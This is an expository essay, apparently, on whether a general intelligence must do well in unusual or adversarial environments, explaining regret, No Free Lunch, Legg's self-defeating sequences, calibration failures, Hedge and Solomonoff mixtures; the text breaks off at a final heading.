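# Must a General Intelligence Cope with Unusual or Adversarial Environments?

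## What the question asks

On most accounts, a general intelligence is an agent that can reach its goals in many kinds of situations, not only the one its makers had in mind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarize the idea as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The phrase doesn't specify how wide the range must be, or whether it includes unusual environments or even ones designed to make a particular agent fail.

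Suppose a program does well at every ordinary task its owners give it. It learns new card games from their rules and plans delivery routes better than the staff do. Then a programmer who has read its code writes a game with two buttons. Before each round, the game runs a copy of the program to find out which button it will press, and puts the prize behind the other one. If the program always does the same thing after the same history, it never wins, while a child pressing buttons at random wins about half the time. Whether this defeat counts against calling the program generally intelligent, or there is some reason to exclude such games, depends on what counts as an environment and what counts as doing well. People mean several different things by both.

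### The loop and its vocabulary

The usual way to describe an agent and its environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. The two take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation (what the agent sees) and a reward (a number measuring how well things are going).

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a Two Coins Game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. Nobody has to explain the aim to the player, because the reward conveys it. A chess match or a driving test can be described the same way, with the goal always part of the environment.

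A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history that could arise. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and the best one if the coins are fair, since exactly one head turns up half the time. "Guess whichever number has come up most often so far" is another, and it does better if the coins are crooked. A policy also covers histories that never happen, which matters once something in the environment can read the policy.

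Which policy is better can depend on how long the game lasts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads from then on.

A prior over environments is the set of weights an agent gives to the possible environments before it observes anything. A player of the Two Coins Game might start 90% sure that the coins are fair and give the other 10% to a crooked pair, each of which lands heads nine times in ten. If both coins land heads on each of the first three tosses, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the crooked pair from 10% to about 79%. A player who gave crooked coins no weight at the start would stay at zero whatever the tosses showed.

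Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, and a common answer is to favour simple ones. Kolmogorov complexity, written K, measures the simplicity of an object by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since no program much shorter than the record will print it. Intelligence tests rely on the same preference for simplicity. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, that fits the four numbers equally well and continues with 58. Giving each environment the weight 2⁻ᴷ turns this preference into a prior, in which every extra bit of description halves the weight.

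Regret is how much less a learner earns than the best alternative in a stated comparison class. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, compares the agent with the best policy for the environment it is actually in. With the crooked coins, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head 18%. Over 100 rounds, a player who always guesses 2 earns $81 on average, and a player who always guesses 1 earns $18. The second player's regret is therefore $63, and it keeps growing as long as the game continues. A player who guesses 1 for ten rounds and then switches to 2 for good has a regret of $6.30, however long the game lasts. We can then say precisely that an agent has learned an environment if its regret grows more slowly than the length of the game, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

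### Four kinds of difficult environment

In an environment that is merely unusual, nobody is working against the learner, but the regularities differ from those that its design and training prepared it for. Legg and Hutter's example is chess with altered rules. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Failure in such a case is informative because the new rules can be learned, and another player does learn them. How unusual an environment may be remains an open question. In the comments under *General intelligence test*, an online essay about testing machines, one reader imagined a world in which whatever has happened before is less likely to happen again. Another replied that this is itself a regularity, which an observer could notice and use.

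An adversarial environment is one that somebody has chosen, or that acts, to make a particular learner do badly. The two-button game is one example. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, describes another. Someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. A more skilled mapmaker would also fail, because the builders can contradict whatever map they see. The question is therefore how much an agent can secure against an opponent, and how much the opponent knows. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, gives the other side nothing to exploit.

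In a policy-dependent environment, rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style and users who adapt to a recommendation system's known habits. *Embedded Agency* gives a clearer example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer wants someone who would not steal even when sure of getting away with it.

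Nobody in that story wishes the agent ill, unlike in the case of the road builders. The story also differs from the two-button game, which contains a copy of one program but awards prizes by the same rule whoever is playing, so the child and the program would get the same prize for the same presses. The interviewer examines the candidates themselves, so two who have behaved identically all their lives can get different answers. This makes it unclear whether the agent should choose the best action or be the kind of agent that gets the best treatment. Newcomb's problem, in which a forecast of the agent's choice determines what a box contains, is the best-known puzzle of this type.

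An environment can also contain traps, which are low-reward states that the agent can never leave. In Kosoy's example, the agent earns 1 per round for as long as it takes action *a*. The first time it takes action *b*, it enters a state where it earns 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. On the first round, the agent can't tell which environment it is in, so it has the same chance of picking *a* in both. In at least one of them, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of entering the trap immediately, and its expected regret is at least about half the total available reward. Trial and error fails here even though the environment has simple rules and no opponent. The agent needs prior knowledge or outside help to do better. Kosoy observes that most known approaches with performance guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many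 fatal mistakes during training.

### Four readings of "perform well"

Legg and Hutter describe another game that shows how the possible standards differ. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, the player gets the note. If the player says no, the questioner keeps it. By the 13th note, an intelligent player has tried both answers and settled on yes. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th note. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern may say no at that point and survive.

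If a general intelligence must perform well in every environment, the sensible player has just failed, and every other agent would fail somewhere too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that one computable environment gives zero reward forever whatever the agent does, so no policy can collect high reward in every computable environment. Kosoy's mirror-image pair shows that no policy can even get the best achievable reward in each environment. A standard that no agent can meet is not much use for telling intelligent agents from unintelligent ones.

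A less strict requirement is that an agent do well on a weighted average of all environments, even if it loses in some of them. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is such an average. The agent that does best on it is Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run and that plans with a simplicity prior over all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. The sensible note-taker passes the test under this reading. A game with a special clause about round 13 needs a longer program than a game without one, and a clause of 20 bits would cut the game's weight to about a millionth. A game that instead shoots people for saying *no* in round 13 is no more complicated, so the exceptions roughly cancel.

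The answer depends on how tasks are weighted. If every possible task gets equal weight, all learning algorithms have the same expected error. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning presupposes some distribution of tasks, whether or not anyone states it.

*General intelligence test* instead defines a general intelligence as an agent that does not perform stupidly in a novel environment. The agent must never act foolishly given what it could have known. The outcome doesn't count, so the player who got shot passes easily and the dim survivor fails. Legg and Hutter take the same view of the game, since they want an intelligent agent to choose the actions most likely to succeed, whether or not it then succeeds. But someone has to decide what a sensible agent would have concluded from twelve banknotes, and that again requires a prior. When readers asked what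 "stupidly" meant, the author conceded that the idea was not yet well defined.

Under the remaining reading, the agent only has to do no worse than the best available alternative. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends a universal sequence predictor (a program that guesses the next symbol of a sequence) on the grounds that no realistic alternative is substantially better, though nobody can be sure it will predict accurately. Our note-taker, who passed under two of the other readings, fails under this one if the alternatives include fixed rules judged in hindsight, because even the rule "always say no" would have let them leave alive, though with nothing.

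That verdict depends on how one measures regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that some definitions judge the agent only from the states it has already reached. An agent that has fallen into a trap they call "Hell" then counts as successful, since every action there is equally bad. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, calculate regret for a trap laid by an adversary. The adversary picks an action that the learner has probability p of playing first, and imposes a loss of 1 on every later round if the learner does play it first. Standard regret swaps in other actions but keeps the learner's real past, so it is zero, because no later action changes the loss. The measure they call policy regret compares the learner with one that had played the alternative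 from the start, and over T rounds it is about pT.

Aiming for the forgiving version, in which an agent only has to become optimal in the long run, can itself be dangerous. Agents designed this way have to keep trying everything, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that they end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that they can no longer cause even their own destruction.

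### What a guarantee covers

These distinctions matter in practice for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Its results typically have the form "in every environment of this class, this agent does at least this well", and they do not apply outside the class. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in and therefore much smaller than it. AIXI is in Alexei's position, and existing proofs that its actions are optimal assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

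That assumption is hard to believe for an agent in Emmy's position. Aryal and colleagues argue that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no manageable set of hypotheses will include a complete description of the world. A Bayesian agent in that situation can become confidently wrong, like the player who gave crooked coins no weight. Even with a correct proof that guessing 1 is the best policy for every environment in their prior, that player would keep losing 63 cents a round with the crooked pair.

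## Proofs that every learner fails somewhere

The player who gave crooked coins no weight kept losing because the prior left out the true environment. Several proofs show that no program can consider every possible environment and so eventually do well in all of them. These proofs rest on different assumptions, and some are much more informative than others about whether a learner is general.

Most of the proofs use a simple environment, a sequence of 0s and 1s that appears one bit at a time. A sequence predictor earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 for each it gets wrong.

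### No free lunch

The best-known result is the No Free Lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves it for search algorithms, which look for the highest or lowest point of an unknown function by trying one input after another. Any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions, if we count only the distinct inputs each has tried. On that average, hill climbing, which moves to higher neighbouring points, is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to lower ones, and neither beats trying inputs at random.

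*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. The three breakfasts can turn out in eight ways. A guessing rule needs an answer for each of the seven histories it could face, so there are 2⁷, or 128, rules.

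The majority rule guesses whichever bit has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 on ties. The alternating rule guesses 1 first and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit.

| Sequence | Correct guesses, majority rule | Correct guesses, alternating rule |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 0 | 3 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 2 | 1 |
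| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The other 126 rules also average 1.5 correct guesses. Every rule gets all three right on one sequence, two right on three sequences, one right on another three, and none right on the last. This is because, after any history, half of the sequences that share it continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so any guess is right in exactly half of the cases.

The calculation gives all eight sequences equal weight, which is a strong assumption. After two 0s, only 000 and 001 are left, and they are equally likely. If longer sequences are also weighted equally, then after 999 zeros the next bit is still as likely to be 1 as 0. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years and, under equal weights, is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

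Weighting all functions equally also puts the vast majority of the weight on functions that are nearly random, according to *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016). Counting programs shows this for strings of bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000 have a Kolmogorov complexity below 990.

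The theorem therefore compares learners in a world where the past contains no information about the future, so they perform equally well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real-world situations. Legg and Hutter, like other advocates of simplicity priors, give structured environments more weight.

Wolpert and Macready agreed that the problems people actually work on don't have a uniform prior. But they argued that knowing the problems have some structure isn't enough to justify a particular algorithm, because one has to know which structure it is. They added that if we average over all possible priors, all algorithms again perform equally well, so the uniform prior is typical in this respect. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who discuss the same argument in Wolpert's earlier work on learning, object that this raises the same question one level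 up, because it gives all priors equal weight. In their view, anyone who says that all learning algorithms are equivalent has to justify the weighting, and Wolpert did not.

Wolpert and Macready's point about justification seems right to the extent that anyone who prefers one learner to another relies on some expectation about the world. But it doesn't follow that all learners are equally general. Even algorithms with equal average performance can differ greatly, as Wolpert and Macready noted. One may beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it by a little on many.

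### Running the learner and doing the opposite

Other proofs need no weighting. They show that for every learning program there is some environment in which it does badly and another program does well. Legg (2006) gives a short proof for sequence prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. The prediction program has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. For any such program, Legg constructs a sequence on which it never stops making mistakes.

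It starts by running the sequence predictor on an empty history and writing down the opposite of its guess. It then runs the predictor on that one-bit history, writes down the opposite of the new guess, and continues this way forever.

The majority rule first guesses 0, because having no bits yet counts as a tie, so the first bit is 1. Now 1 is in the majority, so the rule guesses 1 and the second bit is 0. The count is tied again, so the rule guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The sequence continues as 101010…, with the majority rule wrong on every bit and the alternating rule right on every bit.

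Applying the construction to the alternating rule instead gives 000000…, on which the majority rule never makes a mistake. There is no sequence that both rules learn. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls such a rival an "evil twin" and proves that every sequence predictor has one.

A third rule can improve on both. It counts the mistakes each rule would have made so far and copies the one with fewer, or the majority rule if they are tied. Whenever one of the two stops making mistakes, the third rule eventually stops too, so it learns everything either of them learns. Legg's construction still defeats it with the sequence 11000111000111…, which soon settles into blocks of three. A fourth rule could learn that sequence as well, but the construction would then defeat the fourth. Belot calls such results "better-but-no-best" and quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's conclusion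 that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

The third rule still averages 1.5 correct guesses over the eight three-bit sequences, so the No Free Lunch average doesn't distinguish it from the two rules it combines. But it is more general than either, because it learns all of their sequences, and each of them learns only some of these.

Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal method of inductive reasoning. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) reconstructs Putnam's argument as a conflict between two requirements. A universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. But if a method is computable, we can compute a sequence that always goes against its forecasts, and the method will never detect that pattern. Solomonoff induction, which forecasts with a simplicity prior over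 all programs, can detect every computable pattern only because it is not itself computable, and any version that a computer can run loses this guarantee.

Belot shows that a sequence predictor learns only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Once the predictor has stopped making mistakes, its own guesses determine the rest of the sequence. It can therefore learn at most one sequence for each finite beginning at which the mistakes stop, and there are only countably many finite beginnings. But no program could generate most of the sequences it fails to learn. Among computable sequences, successes and failures are both countably infinite, so Belot needs a subtler notion of size, from topology, to say that failures are far more common. These results don't establish how often a learner will meet the sequences on which it fails.

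### Random guesses and weather forecasts

A sequence predictor that tosses coins is harder to contradict, because nobody can compute its next guess. But anyone who has the program can estimate its probabilities, and Legg adapts the construction to output whichever bit the program is less likely to guess. If the program guesses 1 with probability 0.7, the next bit is 0, and the guess is right 30% of the time. The program does best by giving both bits the same probability. Over 1,000 bits, this raises its score from zero to about 500 correct guesses, which it could get without learning anything. A program that generates the same sequence gets all 1,000 right.

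The statistician Philip Dawid had already pointed out a version of this in 1985, in a comment on a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985). A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other figure. Oakes proved that no forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence of days, by letting the true chance of rain depend on the forecast so that the two are never equal.

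*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a simpler opponent, who looks at each forecast and makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability is below 50%. Someone who always says 30% then gets snow every day, and someone who always says 60% never gets any. The forecast is too low by more than 50 percentage points on snowy days and too high by at least 50 points on the others. At least one of these kinds of day keeps recurring, and the average forecast for that kind never approaches the actual frequency of snow on those days. Choosing at random between forecasting methods doesn't help if the opponent sees the resulting probability, although forecasters who randomise can win some variants of the game.

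A Bayesian forecaster is nevertheless certain of being calibrated, because, as Dawid proved in 1982, it gives probability zero to the sequences on which it fails. Belot shows that those sequences are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding any number of bits to a sequence, one trying to keep the forecaster calibrated and the other trying to spoil its record. The spoiler can win whatever the other player does. The forecaster's confidence therefore comes from its prior, and someone who doubts the prior has no reason to share that confidence.

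### How complex a defeating sequence has to be

Legg's main contribution was to work out how complex these sequences are, which Dawid had not considered. A program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor's program and instructions for running it and reversing its guesses. If the instructions take *c* bits, the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most *c* bits more than the predictor's.

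Suppose a sequence predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above *n*. But that sequence's complexity is at most *c* more than the predictor's, so the predictor must have a complexity above *n* − *c*. If *c* were 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits would itself have a complexity of more than 999,900 bits.

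Programs with this ability exist, and Legg shows that they need not be much larger than the minimum. His example stores a number, *h*, which is how many programs of up to *n* bits produce output forever. Before each guess, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have produced enough output, then copies the next output of one that agrees with everything seen so far. Far enough into the sequence, only the programs that run forever produce enough output, and all the wrong ones have already disagreed with the data. For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed size.

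Finding such a program is difficult because there is no general method for calculating *h*. Legg also proved that above a certain complexity, which he estimated at around 1,000 bits, no one can prove that a particular program has this ability. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs and output the first sequence predictor proved to have the ability. That predictor would have a short description, which contradicts the theorem.

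The theorem implies that no short program can learn *all* sequences up to a high complexity. A short program can still learn some very complex ones. For example, "always guess 0" learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros. A long program may still be bad at prediction.

Another of Legg's results shows that a sequence that defeats a powerful learner may be simple to describe, but in that case it is slow to compute. A single short program can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. To guess the next bit after *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and copies the prediction of the first one that matches the sequence so far. Because this learner is short, the sequence that defeats it also has a short description, but infinitely many of that sequence's bits take at least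 2ⁿ steps to compute, which at the 100th bit would be about 10³⁰.

Legg extends these limits to agents that learn from reward. To choose well, such an agent has to predict which actions will lead to reward, so a very powerful agent must also be complex.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

An agent's actions may change what happens next, so agents can also fail in a way that sequence predictors can't. Leike and Hutter used this fact to prove a result about Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. The standard seems modest but useful, and Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI meets it.

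Every policy is Pareto optimal if the set includes all computable environments. Suppose a rival policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The rival must act differently from the original policy after some history, or it could never earn more. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces this history and then makes all later rewards depend on the next action. The agent receives a reward of 1 forever if it acts as the original policy would, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well everywhere.

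Consider the policy "always press the left button", and a learner that presses left twice and then tries the right button. Suppose they are compared in an environment where the third press determines all the reward. Over 100 rounds, the fixed policy's total reward is 98 higher than the learner's, even though the policy ignores everything it observes. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they favor one policy over its rivals. They are computable even when the policy is not, since each has to store only a finite history and one action.

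Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action. We also learn very little from hearing that one agent beats another in *some* environment, because unless two policies always get the same reward, each beats the other somewhere or could do so in an environment built for the purpose. To compare them, we have to decide which environments matter more, and we can choose badly, since even AIXI behaves terribly under some priors.

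### From failing somewhere to lacking generality

The proofs support the claim that no learner succeeds in every environment. It follows that no learner is generally intelligent only if general intelligence requires such success. As we have seen, that standard is no use for telling agents apart, and people may not meet it either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the proofs cover rules that fully specify what to conclude from which data, and that everyday human reasoning may not be such a rule. If it is, some sequences defeat people too.

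A more serious argument is that, in these proofs, some other learner always succeeds. The majority rule fails on 101010… and the alternating rule doesn't, so the majority rule is missing something that a program can learn. In this case the criticism is fair, but it doesn't depend on the sequence coming from Legg's construction. Things alternate in many ordinary situations, and a learner that never learns this pattern will do badly there even without an adversary.

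The case is different for a sequence predictor that learns every sequence with a description of up to a million bits. The sequence that defeats it has a longer description, so a simplicity prior gives that sequence a weight of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Legg proves that another program can predict the sequence perfectly, but the program in his proof just contains the code that generates the sequence and reads off the next bit. That program may be unable to learn anything else, so doing worse than it on this sequence is not evidence that the predictor is less general. How much a failure counts against a learner therefore depends on how simple the environment is and whether the programs that succeed in it had to learn it.

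This defence is weaker for environments with traps. A sequence predictor that guesses wrong loses one point and can continue, while an agent that takes a single wrong action in a buddy environment loses all later reward. Such an environment can also be very simple. One that punishes a first press of the left button ruins any agent that begins by pressing left. But like Kosoy's trap, it has an equally simple mirror image, which punishes a first press of the right button, so falling into the trap is a sign of low intelligence only if the agent had some evidence about which of the two environments it was in.

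A method can also be general without working everywhere unaided. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user thinks are worth considering. We can then judge the algorithm by whether it does as well as possible with whatever model it receives. They use this standard to explain why cross-validation, which picks the method that did best on data held back for testing, is more sensible than anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that did worst. The same algorithm can be used in medicine and in weather forecasting, although it will fail in either if the user supplies a bad model.

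An agent whose code other people can obtain is still vulnerable to an environment that defeats it, even if its prior gives that environment a low weight. A prior describes how likely an environment is to turn up when nobody has selected it. The programmer with the two-button game selected the environment after reading the agent's code, and needed only a copy of the program and enough computing power to run it.

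## What can be guaranteed against an adversary

The programmer with the two-button game can keep a deterministic program from ever winning. If the program tosses a coin before each press, the programmer can no longer predict its choice by running a copy, and the program wins about half the time, as the child does. So a learner can guarantee itself some success even against an opponent who has read its code. To work out how much, mathematicians compare the learner with a class of alternatives fixed in advance and ask how large its regret can become.

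### Hedge

The classic result concerns a learner that takes advice. In each round it follows one of N "experts", a term that covers any source of advice, however poor. Afterwards it sees how much each expert's advice would have cost, as a loss between 0 and 1. *Lecture Notes* (2019) sets out the Hedge algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
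3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next round.

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, a good value for η is about 0.043, so a mistake (a loss of 1) reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. An expert that has made 100 more mistakes than another has only about 1/73 of the other's weight.

Freund and Schapire showed that Hedge's regret after T rounds is at most √((T/2) ln N) if η = √((8/T) ln N), as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains. In the example this bound is about 107, so if the best expert loses 2,000 points over the 10,000 rounds, Hedge loses at most about 2,107 on average. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that such bounds hold for every sequence of losses, and that no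 algorithm can improve on the rate √(T ln N).

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. When Hedge's expected loss is large, much of the weight must be on experts that are about to lose, so the total shrinks. Each round multiplies it by at most e^(−η × Hedge's expected loss + η²/8). But the total can't fall below the best expert's weight, which is e^(−η × that expert's total loss). Together, these bounds limit the regret to at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is large when η is small, because weight moves away from bad experts slowly, and the second is large when η is large, because single rounds shift the weights too much. The value above balances the two. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler analysis with ηT/2 in place of ηT/8, which doubles the bound to about 215 in our example.

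Adding experts raises the regret bound slowly. With a million of them, it goes from 107 to 263. Even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ experts, about 3.5 million rounds would bring the average regret below 1%, although no computer could store that many weights.

### Why this doesn't contradict the one-half result

Legg's construction works against any randising sequence predictor, including Hedge, by producing whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. Suppose Hedge's only experts are "always 0" and "always 1", and the opponent produces a 1 whenever Hedge is equally likely to guess either bit. After the first 1, Hedge is slightly more likely to guess 1, so the next bit is 0. The experts are then tied again, and the sequence continues as 101010…. Over 1,000 bits, Hedge makes about 509 mistakes on average. Each expert makes 500, so Hedge's regret is about 9, which is within the bound of 19.

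The alternating rule gets every bit of this sequence right. If we add it as a third expert, Hedge starts to follow it, and the opponent has to produce a different sequence. The bound is now about 23, so the opponent can hold Hedge to 500 correct guesses only with a sequence on which each of the three experts makes at least 477 mistakes. In general, an opponent can hold Hedge to half correct only by making the best expert do almost as badly. The program that generates the sequence still gets every bit right, but it isn't among the experts, and adding it would change Hedge and therefore the sequence.

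The guarantee depends on the randomness. An adversary could make any deterministic learner wrong all 1,000 times. At least one of "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least 500 times, so the learner's regret would be at least 500.

Hedge's score of one half is therefore weak evidence against its generality, because its experts' predictions contained no useful information that it failed to use. The choice of experts is a separate issue, and a learner with only two constant rules to choose from is not very general.

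### Every computable rule as an expert

The natural next step is to include every computable rule, with starting weights taken from a prior, as Solomonoff's mixture does. In the version Sterkenburg presents first, the experts are all the computable ways of assigning probabilities to bit sequences, and the mixture's forecast is the weighted average of theirs.

Its guarantee uses a different measure of loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to the bit that came up loses −log₂ p bits, so a forecast of 1/2 means a loss of 1 bit and a forecast of 1/8 a loss of 3. If an expert starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the mixture gives any sequence at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the expert gives it, because the mixture's probability is a weighted average that includes the expert's. The mixture's total loss therefore never exceeds the expert's by more than 20 bits, however long the sequence is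 and whoever chose it. Hedge's bound, by contrast, grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

If a computable process generates the sequence, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For a deterministic computable sequence, Leike and Hutter note that the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

An opponent can still produce whichever bit the mixture gives a lower probability, so that the mixture loses at least 1 bit per round. But the mixture never falls more than a constant behind any computable rule, so every such rule must also lose about 1 bit per round, the same as giving each bit a probability of one half. The opponent can therefore keep the mixture at this level only with sequences that no computable forecaster can usefully predict. Putnam's argument implies that no computable method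 has the same guarantee.

Convergence also requires that a computable process generate the *whole* sequence. An agent's history may not meet this condition, because it includes the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI that applies a universal mixture to actions and observations together. This agent is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

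The mixture can then fail in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 if the agent presses button 1 and 0 if it presses button 0. For some incomputable sequence of presses, the mixture never settles on predicting that the next reward will match the press. The probability it gives to the rewards observed so far shrinks towards zero, even though a person would see the pattern immediately.

A partial remedy is to rescale the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because the mixture includes programs that may stop producing output. With rescaling, the forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. They also don't know whether their agent would ever choose the harmful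 sequence of presses by itself. The positive result covers only what follows actions that are actually taken, so an agent could predict all of that correctly and still be wrong about an action it never tries.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2016, offers a related guarantee, and a computer can run it, though extremely slowly. The method sets a price for each mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted, as if for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and keeps revising its prices. No trader who chooses bets with an efficient program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. To achieve this, the method simulates the traders on limited budgets and looks for prices that leave them no joint profit. The traders have to adjust their orders gradually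 as prices change, so none can switch abruptly at 50% like the opponent who controls the snow. The guarantee doesn't cover a trader with enough computing time to work out the method's future prices.

### Opponents that react to what the learner does

The opponent in the Hedge example could have written out the whole sequence in advance, because Hedge's weights depend only on the experts' losses and not on which expert it picked. Many real opponents respond to the learner's actions, and against them a low regret may mean very little.

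Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who reacts to a certain action by making *every* action cost 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action loses almost every time. Its standard regret still stays constant, because standard regret evaluates the alternatives with the learner's past actions unchanged, so they lose too. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts. Policy regret avoids this problem because it accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different actions.

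By this measure, even a well-regarded algorithm can fail against an opponent who copies it. EXP3 is a relative of Hedge for learners that see only the loss of the action they took. The opponent runs EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. Arora and colleagues report that the probabilities become equal, so with ten actions EXP3 loses about a tenth of a point per round indefinitely. If a player always took the same action, its average loss would shrink to zero. This resembles the two-button game, except that randomising is not enough here.

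A learner can do better if the opponent's memory is limited. If the losses depend only on the current action and the previous five, for example, the learner can divide the game into blocks of 100 rounds and repeat one action throughout each block. After the first five rounds of a block, the losses depend only on the action being repeated, so the average loss over the block is close to what it would have been if the learner had always played that action. An ordinary algorithm can then treat each block as a single round. Arora and colleagues prove that, with a suitable block length, this method has a policy regret bound proportional to T^(2/3). Making the game 100 times as long makes this bound about 22 times as large, compared with 10 times for Hedge. The learner doesn't need to know how long the opponent's memory is. Penalties for switching actions are a common example of limited memory,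 since they depend only on the current action and the previous one.

No such method works against an opponent who never forgets, such as the one who punishes a certain first action forever. With ten actions, this opponent can always pick one that the learner has at least a 10% chance of playing first, so the policy regret grows by at least about a tenth of a point per round. Hedge receives every expert's loss, so it can identify a bad expert without following it. A learner that receives only the results of its own actions has to try an action to learn its loss, and a single trial may be punished forever.

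### Agents that eventually act optimally

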